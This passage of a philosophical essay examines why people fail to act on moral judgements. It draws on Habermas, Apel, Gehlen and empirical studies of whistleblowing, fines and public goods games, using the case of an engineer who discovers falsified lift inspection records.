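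Johnson and his colleagues studied a stronger form of protection. American employers could traditionally dismiss a worker for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in a growing number of states made an exception, forbidding employers to fire people for claiming injury compensation or for whistleblowing. Employees who won such cases could receive punitive damages. By 1990, 42 states recognised such an exception. Because the states adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare changes in injury rates between states that had just adopted it and states that hadn't. They found that the exception reduced workplace injuries by 11 to 13 per cent. Statutes against retaliation had less consistent effects, and reduced injuries more where the penalties were larger.

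These results measure injuries, so they don't show that more people reported anything. Employers may have made their workplaces safer because they expected workers to speak up. The courts also protected compensation claims, which could explain much of the effect. But Johnson and colleagues found a larger reduction in injuries among unionised employers, and unions help their members learn their rights and file claims. Legal protection seems to help people more when an organisation helps them use it.

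Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment benefits rose sharply, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints can't all have been frivolous.

This evidence comes closest to the engineer's case. Unemployment benefits make losing a job less disastrous but don't reward complaining, so they give no new reason to complain to a worker who has no wish to. Presumably some workers already had a motive to complain, but fear had held them back. We can't tell how many had a *moral* motive. Someone who complains about a faulty saw may be worried about his own fingers, whereas the engineer wants to protect other people.

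### Gehlen on relief from decision

The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) also thought that institutions relieve people of burdens, but he wanted them to take on much more. In *Man* (1940) he described human beings as deficient animals that lack the reliable instincts of other species and are open to far more impressions and impulses than they can deal with. Institutions give them some of the stability that instincts give other animals. Someone who starts work at eight and greets people as everyone else does can think about other things. Gehlen later worried that constant criticism would destroy this stability and leave people insecure.

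Gehlen is right that not having to decide can be an advantage. A pilot who runs through a checklist before every flight doesn't decide each time whether safety is worth ten minutes. If the engineer reported every irregularity as a matter of routine, she would have no chance to talk herself out of reporting one.

But bad institutions can also relieve people of decisions. The rule in the engineer's crew is that nobody reports a workmate, so nobody has to decide whether to. If we value institutions mainly because they spare people the trouble of thinking, we have no reason to prefer a safety checklist to the crew's rule, which may well be more stable.

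Habermas criticised Gehlen along these lines. In a passage that he repeats in *Morality and Ethical Life*, he argues that people need morality because they become who they are through their relationships with others, who can hurt them by humiliating or excluding them. He denies that the need comes from biological weaknesses, such as their helplessness as infants. On this view, institutions have to guarantee that people treat each other with consideration "in a way that is effective in actual conduct". The crew's rule gives its members an easy life without any consideration for the passengers.

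Law, as Habermas conceives it, relieves people of some of the burden of moral judgment while letting them question its rules. The engineer can usually follow the seven-day rule without thinking about it. If the rule starts to produce hundreds of useless reports, she and others can ask for the reasons behind it and campaign to change it.

### The extended will

Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, compare self-control to arithmetic. Most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, because they forget the intermediate results before they can add them up, but they find it easy with pencil and paper. Similarly, Heath and Anderson think, people who seem to have tremendous willpower have often arranged their lives so that they rarely need it.

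A person who means to go running before breakfast can leave her shoes in front of the coffee maker. Someone who wastes time on email can close the program, so checking it takes a little effort. Other people can help even more. Deadlines often work even though everyone knows they are artificial and nothing terrible will happen if they are missed. Some people exercise only if skipping it would let down their team. Couples may give each other what Heath and Anderson call a "license to nag".

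The engineer could use several of these techniques. She could address an envelope to the regulator on Friday and leave it by the front door. She could tell her sister that she is going to report on Monday and ask her to ring that evening.

Heath and Anderson cite as evidence students in their first years at college, who procrastinate much more than the general public. Their procrastination is a poor predictor of how they will work in other settings, so it can't simply be a character trait. Heath and Anderson suggest that these students procrastinate because they no longer have the support they had at home and school, including from their parents. This is plausible, though long assignments and few fixed hours may also contribute.

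Later research casts doubt on some of the chapter's evidence. Heath and Anderson cite experiments in which people who had just resisted one temptation were worse at resisting another, as if willpower tired with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found almost no such effect. But the chapter's main argument doesn't depend on these experiments, since arranging to avoid a temptation can be easier than resisting it even for someone who isn't tired.

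In *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (2013), Anderson argues that autonomy includes the ability to carry out one's own decisions as well as the ability to make them. He calls the ability to carry them out *executive* autonomy, and says that people can support it in various ways. On this view, the engineer can still govern herself if she needs her sister to ring, because the call helps her keep to the decision she made herself on Friday, when she could think calmly. Gehlen's institutions, by contrast, spare people the need to decide.

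The contrast is less sharp for supports that nobody chose. Heath and Anderson say that many of the most effective supports "are not built by us but built for us". British pubs used to close early and television stations used to stop broadcasting around midnight, which helped people get to bed without having to decide to. They admit that this argument could encourage paternalism. One safeguard would be to ask, as we did of upbringing, whether a person who understood how these supports work could still approve of them.

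Heath and Anderson write about dirty dishes and postponed medical tests, where the person who delays is usually the one who suffers. Their techniques should work for moral duties too, because people put those off in similar ways. But an extended will, like a strong identity, helps people carry out bad judgements as well as good ones.

### Can a fine weaken the motive it was meant to support?

If the state fines people for doing wrong, they may stop asking whether an act is wrong and ask only what it costs. Psychologists and economists call this *crowding out*. If it were common, legal sanctions might make people who were already acting on moral insight less likely to do so.

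The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and if a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they abolished it. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

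| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres abolished it. People often explain this by saying that parents had felt guilty about taking advantage of a kind teacher, but once the fine was introduced, they felt they were buying a cheap service, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

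Gneezy and Rustichini offer this explanation and another that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late, so a purely selfish parent might have worried that the centre would eventually expel her child. When the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, she would have learned that its manager was not the sort of person who expels children. She would still have known this after the fine was removed, which would explain why lateness didn't fall again. To explain the same result, the guilt explanation needs the further assumption that people go on treating something as a commodity after its price is removed. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't rule out either explanation.

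*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the experiment, this time recording each family separately. Lateness rose again when six centres introduced the fine, and rose further when they removed it. It increased most among families who had often been late already. If the fine worked mainly by relieving guilt, we might expect a larger change among families whose guilt had kept them punctual. But the families who were often late may have had the most to gain from extra time, so this isn't decisive.

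Fines don't always have this effect. In online surveys based on the day-care study, people said that a fine would make them late less often, though what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. A French city later fined late parents, and lateness fell. The city had included parents in the planning and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. This result fits both explanations, because the parents had heard why lateness was wrong and also knew that something worse than a fine could happen to them.

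Rewards have mixed effects too. In an experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some Swedish students a small payment to take the health examination for new blood donors. Among women, the payment reduced the rate of agreement by almost half, but not if they could give the money to charity. It made no clear difference among men. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed 19 rewards that researchers had offered to actual donors and found that 18 had increased donations.

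The evidence on whistleblowers is similarly divided. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that larger rewards led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger proportion of them. Even if the money put some people off, it evidently attracted more, and they didn't mainly bring weak cases. But Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) concluded from a survey experiment that rewards can be unnecessary, and may even backfire, when people already consider the misconduct seriously wrong. The engineer is such a person, and she might hesitate to claim a reward because her colleagues would say she did it for the money.

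The effect of an incentive seems to depend on what people think it means. When Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents for plastic bags in 2002, shoppers soon used over 90 per cent fewer of them. The government had campaigned beforehand about litter, and carrying a plastic bag became slightly embarrassing. The American legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a *price*, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a *sanction*, which they incur for doing something forbidden. The Haifa parents could easily take their fine for a price, because it was small and came without any criticism. If a court sentences someone for falsifying safety records and explains why, he is less likely to see the sentence as a price.

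### Removing obstacles and replacing motives

The objection that sanctions replace moral motives is therefore right about some kinds of institutional support but not all. We can tell which kinds by asking what each would do for Patrick, who readily agrees that he has moral duties but has never cared about them.

Rewards and penalties can replace moral insight, whereas protection only helps people who already have a motive to report wrongdoing. Suppose Patrick works at the lift company and has no motive to report the false records. Protection from dismissal, a confidential channel or higher unemployment benefits would make reporting easier, but they wouldn't give him a reason to do it. If the regulator offers him £10,000, he will report the records this afternoon, and he might also do so if he could go to prison for keeping quiet.

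This shows what a support *can* do, but people often have several motives, and we may not know which one led them to act. If the engineer posts her report and later discovers a reward, the money wasn't her motive. If she knew about the reward all along, we can ask whether she would still have claimed it after learning that the inspections were pointless. If so, she was reporting at least partly for the money.

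The phone call from her sister falls somewhere in between. It gives the engineer a new motive, because she would be embarrassed to admit that she had done nothing, and might be even if she had stopped thinking about the passengers. Kant might say that embarrassment makes her motive impure. But she arranged the call on Friday because she thought she ought to report, and she could have cancelled it if she had found a good reason not to report. Unlike a bribe, the embarrassment helps her carry out a judgement she reached on moral grounds.

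One law can also affect two people differently. A manager who would have to pay damages for sacking the engineer has a reason to keep her on even if he cares nothing about passengers, so for him the law may replace a moral motive. For the engineer, the law only removes a danger, and she can act on her moral insight partly because he is protecting his own interests.

It is fine for prudence to replace moral motives in people like the manager, since a lift inspected for fear of a fine is just as safe as one inspected out of respect for the law. But people who act only from prudence will do only what somebody checks. The colleagues who signed the false records knew that the regulator asked to see a signed form for each lift, so they supplied one. To get the lifts inspected, the public needs either a regulator who goes to look at them or mechanics who care whether the lifts are safe.

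## What can morality ask when others do not comply or institutions fail?

Suppose the regulator never inspects the lifts and none of the mechanics cares. The engineer could still report the false records, but she would be alone, and perhaps nobody would read her report. Habermas doubts that we can demand this of her. In *Justification and Application* he says we can reasonably expect people to be autonomous only where society is arranged so that acting on good reasons doesn't necessarily conflict with their own interests. He also says that moral commands are valid only if people generally follow them.

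The second claim comes from (U), which tests norms as if people generally observed them. The engineers who accepted the duty to report assumed that most of their colleagues would report too. If hardly anyone does, an engineer who follows the norm carries a burden that neither she nor the others agreed to.

Taken literally, though, the claim would let people abolish a norm by breaking it. Once enough mechanics had falsified their records, the rule against doing so would no longer be valid, and the colleague who signed would have done nothing wrong. Habermas can't want that. It is more sensible to say that the norm is still justified, and that widespread disregard changes what we can demand of someone who would suffer by following it alone. This also fits his next point, that valid commands don't require people to sacrifice themselves, though he admires those who do so under barbarous conditions.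 Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

Reasonable expectation therefore adds a fifth explanation of the engineer's silence. She may accept the norm, care about the passengers, and correctly conclude that nobody can require her to report in a company like hers. She would then be acting in line with her judgement, so her silence wouldn't be weakness of will. Habermas can also be more lenient towards the mother who put her children's security first. He denies that their security could outweigh an established duty, but he can ask whether anyone could reasonably expect her to risk their security.

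### Four people with 20 tokens each

Economists study this problem with the *public goods game*. Four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

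The table shows what one player ends with if everyone contributes either everything or nothing.

| Other players who contribute | She contributes | She keeps her tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

If she alone keeps her tokens, she gets 44 and the others get 24 each. Whatever the others do, she loses 12 tokens by contributing.

Habermas can't mean that we may expect people to do their duty only when it costs them nothing, because contributing costs 12 tokens even if all the others contribute, and we could then never expect it of anyone. It is better to compare her final total with the 20 tokens she would have if nobody cooperated. We can fairly expect her to contribute if at least two others do, because she then ends with more than 20, although she could get still more by cheating them. We can't fairly expect it if only one other person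 contributes, or none, because she would end with less than 20 while the others profit from her good conduct.

Someone who thinks people ought to contribute but keeps her tokens when the other three have contributed may well be weak-willed. If she keeps them when nobody else has contributed, she may be doing what she thinks is right. A researcher who recorded only her general opinion and her contribution would find the same judgement–action gap in both cases.

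### What people do in the game

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment in which 44 students in Zurich played this game once, for money. Each student filled in a table with the amount she would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from zero to 20 tokens. About half were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average contribution rose to about half of their tokens, then gave less as it rose further.

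Most of the conditional cooperators planned to give slightly less than the others, which can greatly reduce contributions when people play repeatedly. If everyone starts by giving 15 tokens and then gives 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 5 tokens after ten more rounds, even though nobody decided to stop cooperating.

These students behaved much as we would expect if they accepted a duty to contribute provided others did. But the researchers didn't ask them what was right. Some may simply have hated being exploited, and others may have misunderstood the game. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues found that many people also matched the contributions of computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity.

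Players often contribute more if they can punish each other. Fehr and Gächter tested this with 240 students in an experiment published in 2002. After each round, a player could pay one token to take three from someone else in her group. The researchers changed the groups every round so that no two players met again and nobody could profit later from having punished a free rider. Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once. About three quarters contributed 15 tokens or more in the final round with punishment, whereas about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the final round without it.

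Punishing a free rider is a kind of contribution, since the punisher pays and others benefit when the free rider contributes more. A purely selfish player would leave it to somebody else. Fehr and Gächter thought that anger moved people to punish free riders, and players who read about similar cases said they would feel such anger. So the students who kept cooperation going by punishing did something nobody could have required of them, though their motives may not have been especially moral.

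Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter then ran a version of the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and published the results in 2008. This time the groups stayed together for ten rounds. With punishment available, students in Boston contributed 18.0 tokens on average, and students in Athens 5.7. One reason was that in some cities people often punished players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which the researchers called *antisocial punishment*. In Muscat it was about as severe as the punishment of free riders.

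Some of these punishers were probably taking revenge for earlier punishment, and others may have resented being made to look bad. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where surveys found people more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 groups of students, we can't tell whether weak institutions produce this behaviour, it weakens them, or both.

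If the engineer reported the records, her crew would probably stop eating lunch with her. This would be antisocial punishment, though they wouldn't consider it antisocial, because in their view she would have betrayed them. Giving people the means to punish each other therefore helps only if, unlike her crew, they already punish the right people.

### Who goes first?

If most people will do their part only when others do, someone has to begin. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on a few individuals. We can adapt his example to a lift company with 100 employees. One will speak up about the false records even if nobody else has. Another will speak up once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who is waiting for the other 99. The first employee speaks up, then the second, and eventually all 100 do.

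If the employee who was waiting for one person to speak up is replaced by somebody who is waiting for two, the first employee speaks up, nobody follows, and the manager fires her. Only one member of the workforce has changed, and the others care as much as they did before. So a whole company's silence is poor evidence that its members are indifferent or weak-willed.

Successful movements have made the first step easier. In December 1955 the police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. (Virginia Durr, who nearly left college rather than eat with a Black student, was one of three people who went to the jail to get Parks out.) Local women distributed leaflets asking Black residents to stay off the buses for one day, the following Monday. The residents didn't have to commit to a long campaign, and on Monday they could see the nearly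 empty buses going by. That evening thousands met in a church and voted to continue the boycott, which lasted 381 days.

An experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, published in 2006, suggests how institutions can grow from a small beginning. Before each round of a public goods game, players chose between a community with sanctions and one without. At first only about a third chose sanctions. But some of them contributed generously and paid to punish those who didn't, and their community soon earned more than the other. After 30 rounds, more than nine out of ten players had joined it. But the players could see what everyone earned and switch communities freely, while citizens of a badly governed country usually can't leave so easily.

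Habermas admits that discourse can't create the conditions it needs. He calls this a problem on the "input side" of discourse, matching the gap between judgement and action on the output side. People may lack institutions in which to argue, or the upbringing that would have taught them how. Sometimes they are so poor or badly treated that nobody needs an argument to see what is wrong. Under such conditions, he says, moral issues become issues of political ethics, and the question is how to justify political action that aims to create a decent form of life.

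He looks to social movements for this but limits what they may do. He denies that a revolutionary party may act for everyone else without answering to them. In an essay from 1983, when protesters were blockading American missile bases in West Germany, he defended civil disobedience as a symbolic appeal to the majority. Protesters could break particular laws, but they had to be non-violent, act in public, and accept the legal consequences. They also had to appeal to principles on which the constitution itself rests, not just their private convictions.

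That suits a country where courts work and newspapers report what happens. Someone who protests openly against a dictatorship may disappear, and Habermas says less about what she may do instead.

### Apel's part B

Apel thought this was too important to leave outside moral theory. *Political Responsibility for a Globalised World* highlights his use of Max Weber's work to examine the shortcomings of his own ethics of principle. Weber, a German sociologist, argued in 1919 that a politician has to answer for the foreseeable consequences of her actions, including those that arise because other people behave badly. She can't excuse those consequences by saying that her actions would have been right if everyone had behaved well.

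Apel therefore divided discourse ethics into two parts. Part A justifies settling conflicts by agreement among everyone affected. Part B concerns what to do where people don't yet do this. According to *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch*, he thought (U) would be unobjectionable only in a world where everyone naturally dealt with moral disputes through discourse.

In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990), Apel explains why sincere people may still have to act strategically, that is, to influence others by threats, bargaining or concealment instead of reasons. Suppose two politicians negotiating disarmament both fully accept discourse ethics, but neither can be certain that the other does. Each is responsible for millions of people, who will suffer if she mistakenly relies on the other's honesty. Apel calls this the basic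 paradox of political ethics. He thinks nearly everyone faces a version of it, because most people are responsible for someone, even if only themselves or their family.

But Apel denies that strategic bargaining could *replace* moral argument. Members of a mafia can negotiate a stable agreement about the drug trade that suits them all but harms everyone else. The mechanics who covered for each other had a similar arrangement, which left out the passengers. Apel also points out that someone who keeps an agreement only out of self-interest has a reason to break it whenever that is safe.

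Part B accordingly permits people to act strategically when this is necessary to protect those they are responsible for, but it also requires them to work over the long term to create conditions in which people can rely on discourse instead. They should therefore go as far towards trust as they responsibly can. For example, a government might destroy some of its missiles and invite inspectors to watch, but keep the rest until the other side has done the same.

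The engineer could copy the false records without telling her manager and send them to the regulator anonymously. If he asked what she was doing at the photocopier, part B might even allow her to lie, provided she could justify the lie to everyone affected once it was safe. She would also have to help change the company, perhaps by pressing the trade union to demand a confidential channel, so that the next person who finds false records doesn't have to act in secret.

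This is more useful to her than Habermas's admiration for people who sacrifice themselves, because it gives her an option between heroism and silence. But part B can also be badly misused. A manager might conceal the records "for now" because a scandal would ruin the company, and promise himself to introduce honest inspections when business improves. Apel requires that strategic action actually serve the long-term goal, but governments have often been sure that theirs did. The safest check is whether people are already taking any steps towards trust. If the government keeps all its missiles and refuses to admit inspectors, we have little reason to believe that it is working towards disarmament.

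Habermas rejected Apel's addition. He thought that a principle for testing norms couldn't also set a historical goal, and that people have to work out together, through politics and law, how to change their institutions. Cenci (2020), in *Apel versus Habermas*, traces the dispute to two largely incompatible conceptions of practical reason. Habermas limits morality to duties, while Apel's conception also includes a goal.

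Habermas is right that no principle could determine how much secrecy is justified for the engineer this month. But Apel seems right that she has some duty to help create better conditions. If nobody had such a duty, each generation in an unjust society could truthfully say that it had broken no reasonable rule, and the society would stay unjust. Apel's principle gives everyone a share in the work of reform, but he still can't say who should take the first dangerous step, and in Granovetter's example somebody has to speak up before anyone else will.

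### Böckenförde's circle

Good institutions in turn depend on people who care. A regulator cannot do its job if its inspectors take bribes or voters let the government close it. In a 1964 lecture, the German legal scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, later a constitutional judge, stated the problem in what Germans now call the Böckenförde dictum: "The liberal, secularised state lives by prerequisites which it cannot guarantee itself."

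Böckenförde thought a free society has to regulate itself through the moral convictions of its members. A state that tried to produce those convictions by force would no longer be liberal. Many people have quoted the dictum to argue that democracy needs Christianity. Böckenförde was a Catholic and did ask whether the state might depend on the bonds that religion gives its citizens, but he was also urging other Catholics to accept the secular state as an opportunity for freedom.

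Habermas answered him in January 2004 at the Catholic Academy in Munich, in a debate with Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI. He separated two questions that the dictum tends to combine. One is whether a constitution needs religion to justify it. Habermas said it doesn't, because citizens can justify a constitution to each other through a fair democratic process.

The other question is where citizens get their motives. The state can require people to obey the law, but it expects more of them as citizens who make the law. They should vote and speak up, sometimes for the sake of strangers, and the state can't force them to do this in the right spirit. Habermas thought democratic politics could itself produce some of this *solidarity*, a willingness to stand up for one another. When citizens argue about what their constitution means, or about how to remember their country's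 crimes, they may become attached to the constitution's principles.

Their attachment can also weaken over time. Habermas worried that as markets govern more of people's lives, citizens may start acting like isolated individuals who use their rights only as weapons against each other. He concluded that the state has good reason to protect every cultural source of solidarity, including religion. Believers may have preserved insights that others have lost, and can sometimes translate them into terms that everyone can accept. His example was the idea that human beings are made in God's image, which people have translated into the equal dignity of all.

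Ratzinger agreed that faith and reason should learn from each other. He thought each could become dangerous alone, and gave religious terrorism and the atomic bomb as examples. But he was less confident that a democratic process could justify its own foundations, since majorities can be blind or unjust.

Habermas's reply to the circle is that citizens' concern and fair institutions can strengthen each other over time. Citizens who care a little can build somewhat fair institutions, which give the next generation more reason to care. The players who moved to the community with sanctions did something like this. But concern and institutions can also weaken each other, and Habermas offers no guarantee that they won't.

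His doubts had grown by 2007, when he published *An Awareness of What Is Missing*. The essay opens with the 1991 memorial service for the Swiss writer Max Frisch, an agnostic who had arranged for it to be held in a Zurich church, without a priest or a blessing. Habermas took this as a sign that modern people have found no adequate replacement for religious ways of facing death. He raised a similar worry about justice. People can use secular reason to work out what they owe each other, but he feared it was too weak to keep them aware of violations of solidarity around the world, of "what cries out to heaven".

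Habermas had earlier said that when people lost the hope of salvation, they lost their strongest individual motive for obeying moral commands. The later essay is about acting together, which may need something different. A believer who hopes to be saved can avoid doing wrong herself whatever her neighbours do, but she can't organise a boycott alone.

In a lecture at Leuven in 2013, he described solidarity as something very like conditional cooperation. He distinguished it from moral duty, and said that someone who acts in solidarity accepts a disadvantage because she trusts others to do the same for her if necessary. If this is right, a society whose members have excellent moral judgement can still have too little solidarity because they have stopped trusting each other.

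It is hard to tell how much religion contributes to that trust. The Montgomery boycotters met in churches and heard their cause described in the language of the Bible. But the city's white churches taught from the same Bible, and many of their members supported segregation. Black churches also gave the boycott large halls, regular meetings and leaders who weren't paid by white employers. Perhaps the boycotters needed these more than any doctrine, though many of them would have denied it.

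Students in Copenhagen were among the most cooperative of the 16 groups, and few Danes regularly go to church. This counts against the idea that people can't cooperate without an active faith. Böckenförde could answer that Danes still rely on habits inherited from centuries of Lutheranism. That may be true, but it is hard to test because we can't observe a country that never had a religion.

### When the condition becomes an excuse

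The colleague who signed the false records could appeal to the idea of reasonable expectation. He could say that everyone signed, and that insisting on real inspections would have made him finish his rounds late and lose his bonus. If ten mechanics all reason this way, the conduct of the other nine excuses each of them, and nobody inspects the lifts.

His excuse is weak partly because he would have lost so little by working honestly. Habermas's condition protects people who would otherwise become victims. If it also protected everyone who would be slightly better off by cheating, the player who kept her tokens and got 44 could use it too.

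Philosophers disagree about what a person owes when others fail to do their share. Liam Murphy argues that duties to help others don't increase because other people neglect theirs. This sounds right when neighbours evade their taxes, since few of us think we should pay theirs as well. It sounds much worse in a variation on Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are on the bank. One adult walks away. The other has already pulled out one child and could easily save the second. It would be monstrous for her to leave the second child to drown because she had done her share.

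The engineer resembles the adult who stayed. If she reports lift 4, the regulator may close it even if nobody else in the trade reports anything. Her colleagues' silence makes reporting more dangerous, but not pointless. Her only possible excuse is therefore what she would personally suffer, weighed against what could happen to the passengers. The possible loss of her job is not enough to excuse her if the lift might fall tomorrow, but it would be hard to demand that she report if a dictator's police would torture her.

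She also has to estimate the danger honestly, and people have a strong interest in overestimating it. Batson's students misread a coin toss when only a few raffle tickets were at stake. She might also be wrong about her colleagues. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The great majority said yes, but most underestimated how many others in the room had said the same. The researchers corrected some of the men's estimates and then offered all the men the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32 per cent of those who had learned the true figure did so, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

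These men learned only that others already agreed with them about letting women work, and no one gave them a new argument for it. Some of the mechanics may be equally mistaken about each other. The engineer is guessing that nobody else would back her, and she could find out by talking to a mechanic she trusts.

Anyone who judges a demand reasonable or unreasonable has to be able to justify that judgment to everyone concerned. The passengers can't insist that the engineer ruin her life for them, since none of them would accept a rule that required them to do the same for others. But the engineer can't decide by considering only her own fears. She would have to give the mother of the two-year-old a reason for her silence that the mother could accept while knowing what each of them stood to lose.

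The mother might accept that the engineer couldn't sign a report. She would then ask why the engineer hadn't sent an unsigned one, hung an "out of order" sign on lift 4, or at least refused to sign any records herself. Even when nobody can reasonably expect a person to do her full duty, a less demanding part of it usually remains, and she can still fail to do that part through weakness of will. If the engineer agrees that she ought to send an unsigned report, could do so safely, and keeps putting it off, she can't blame the company for the delay.
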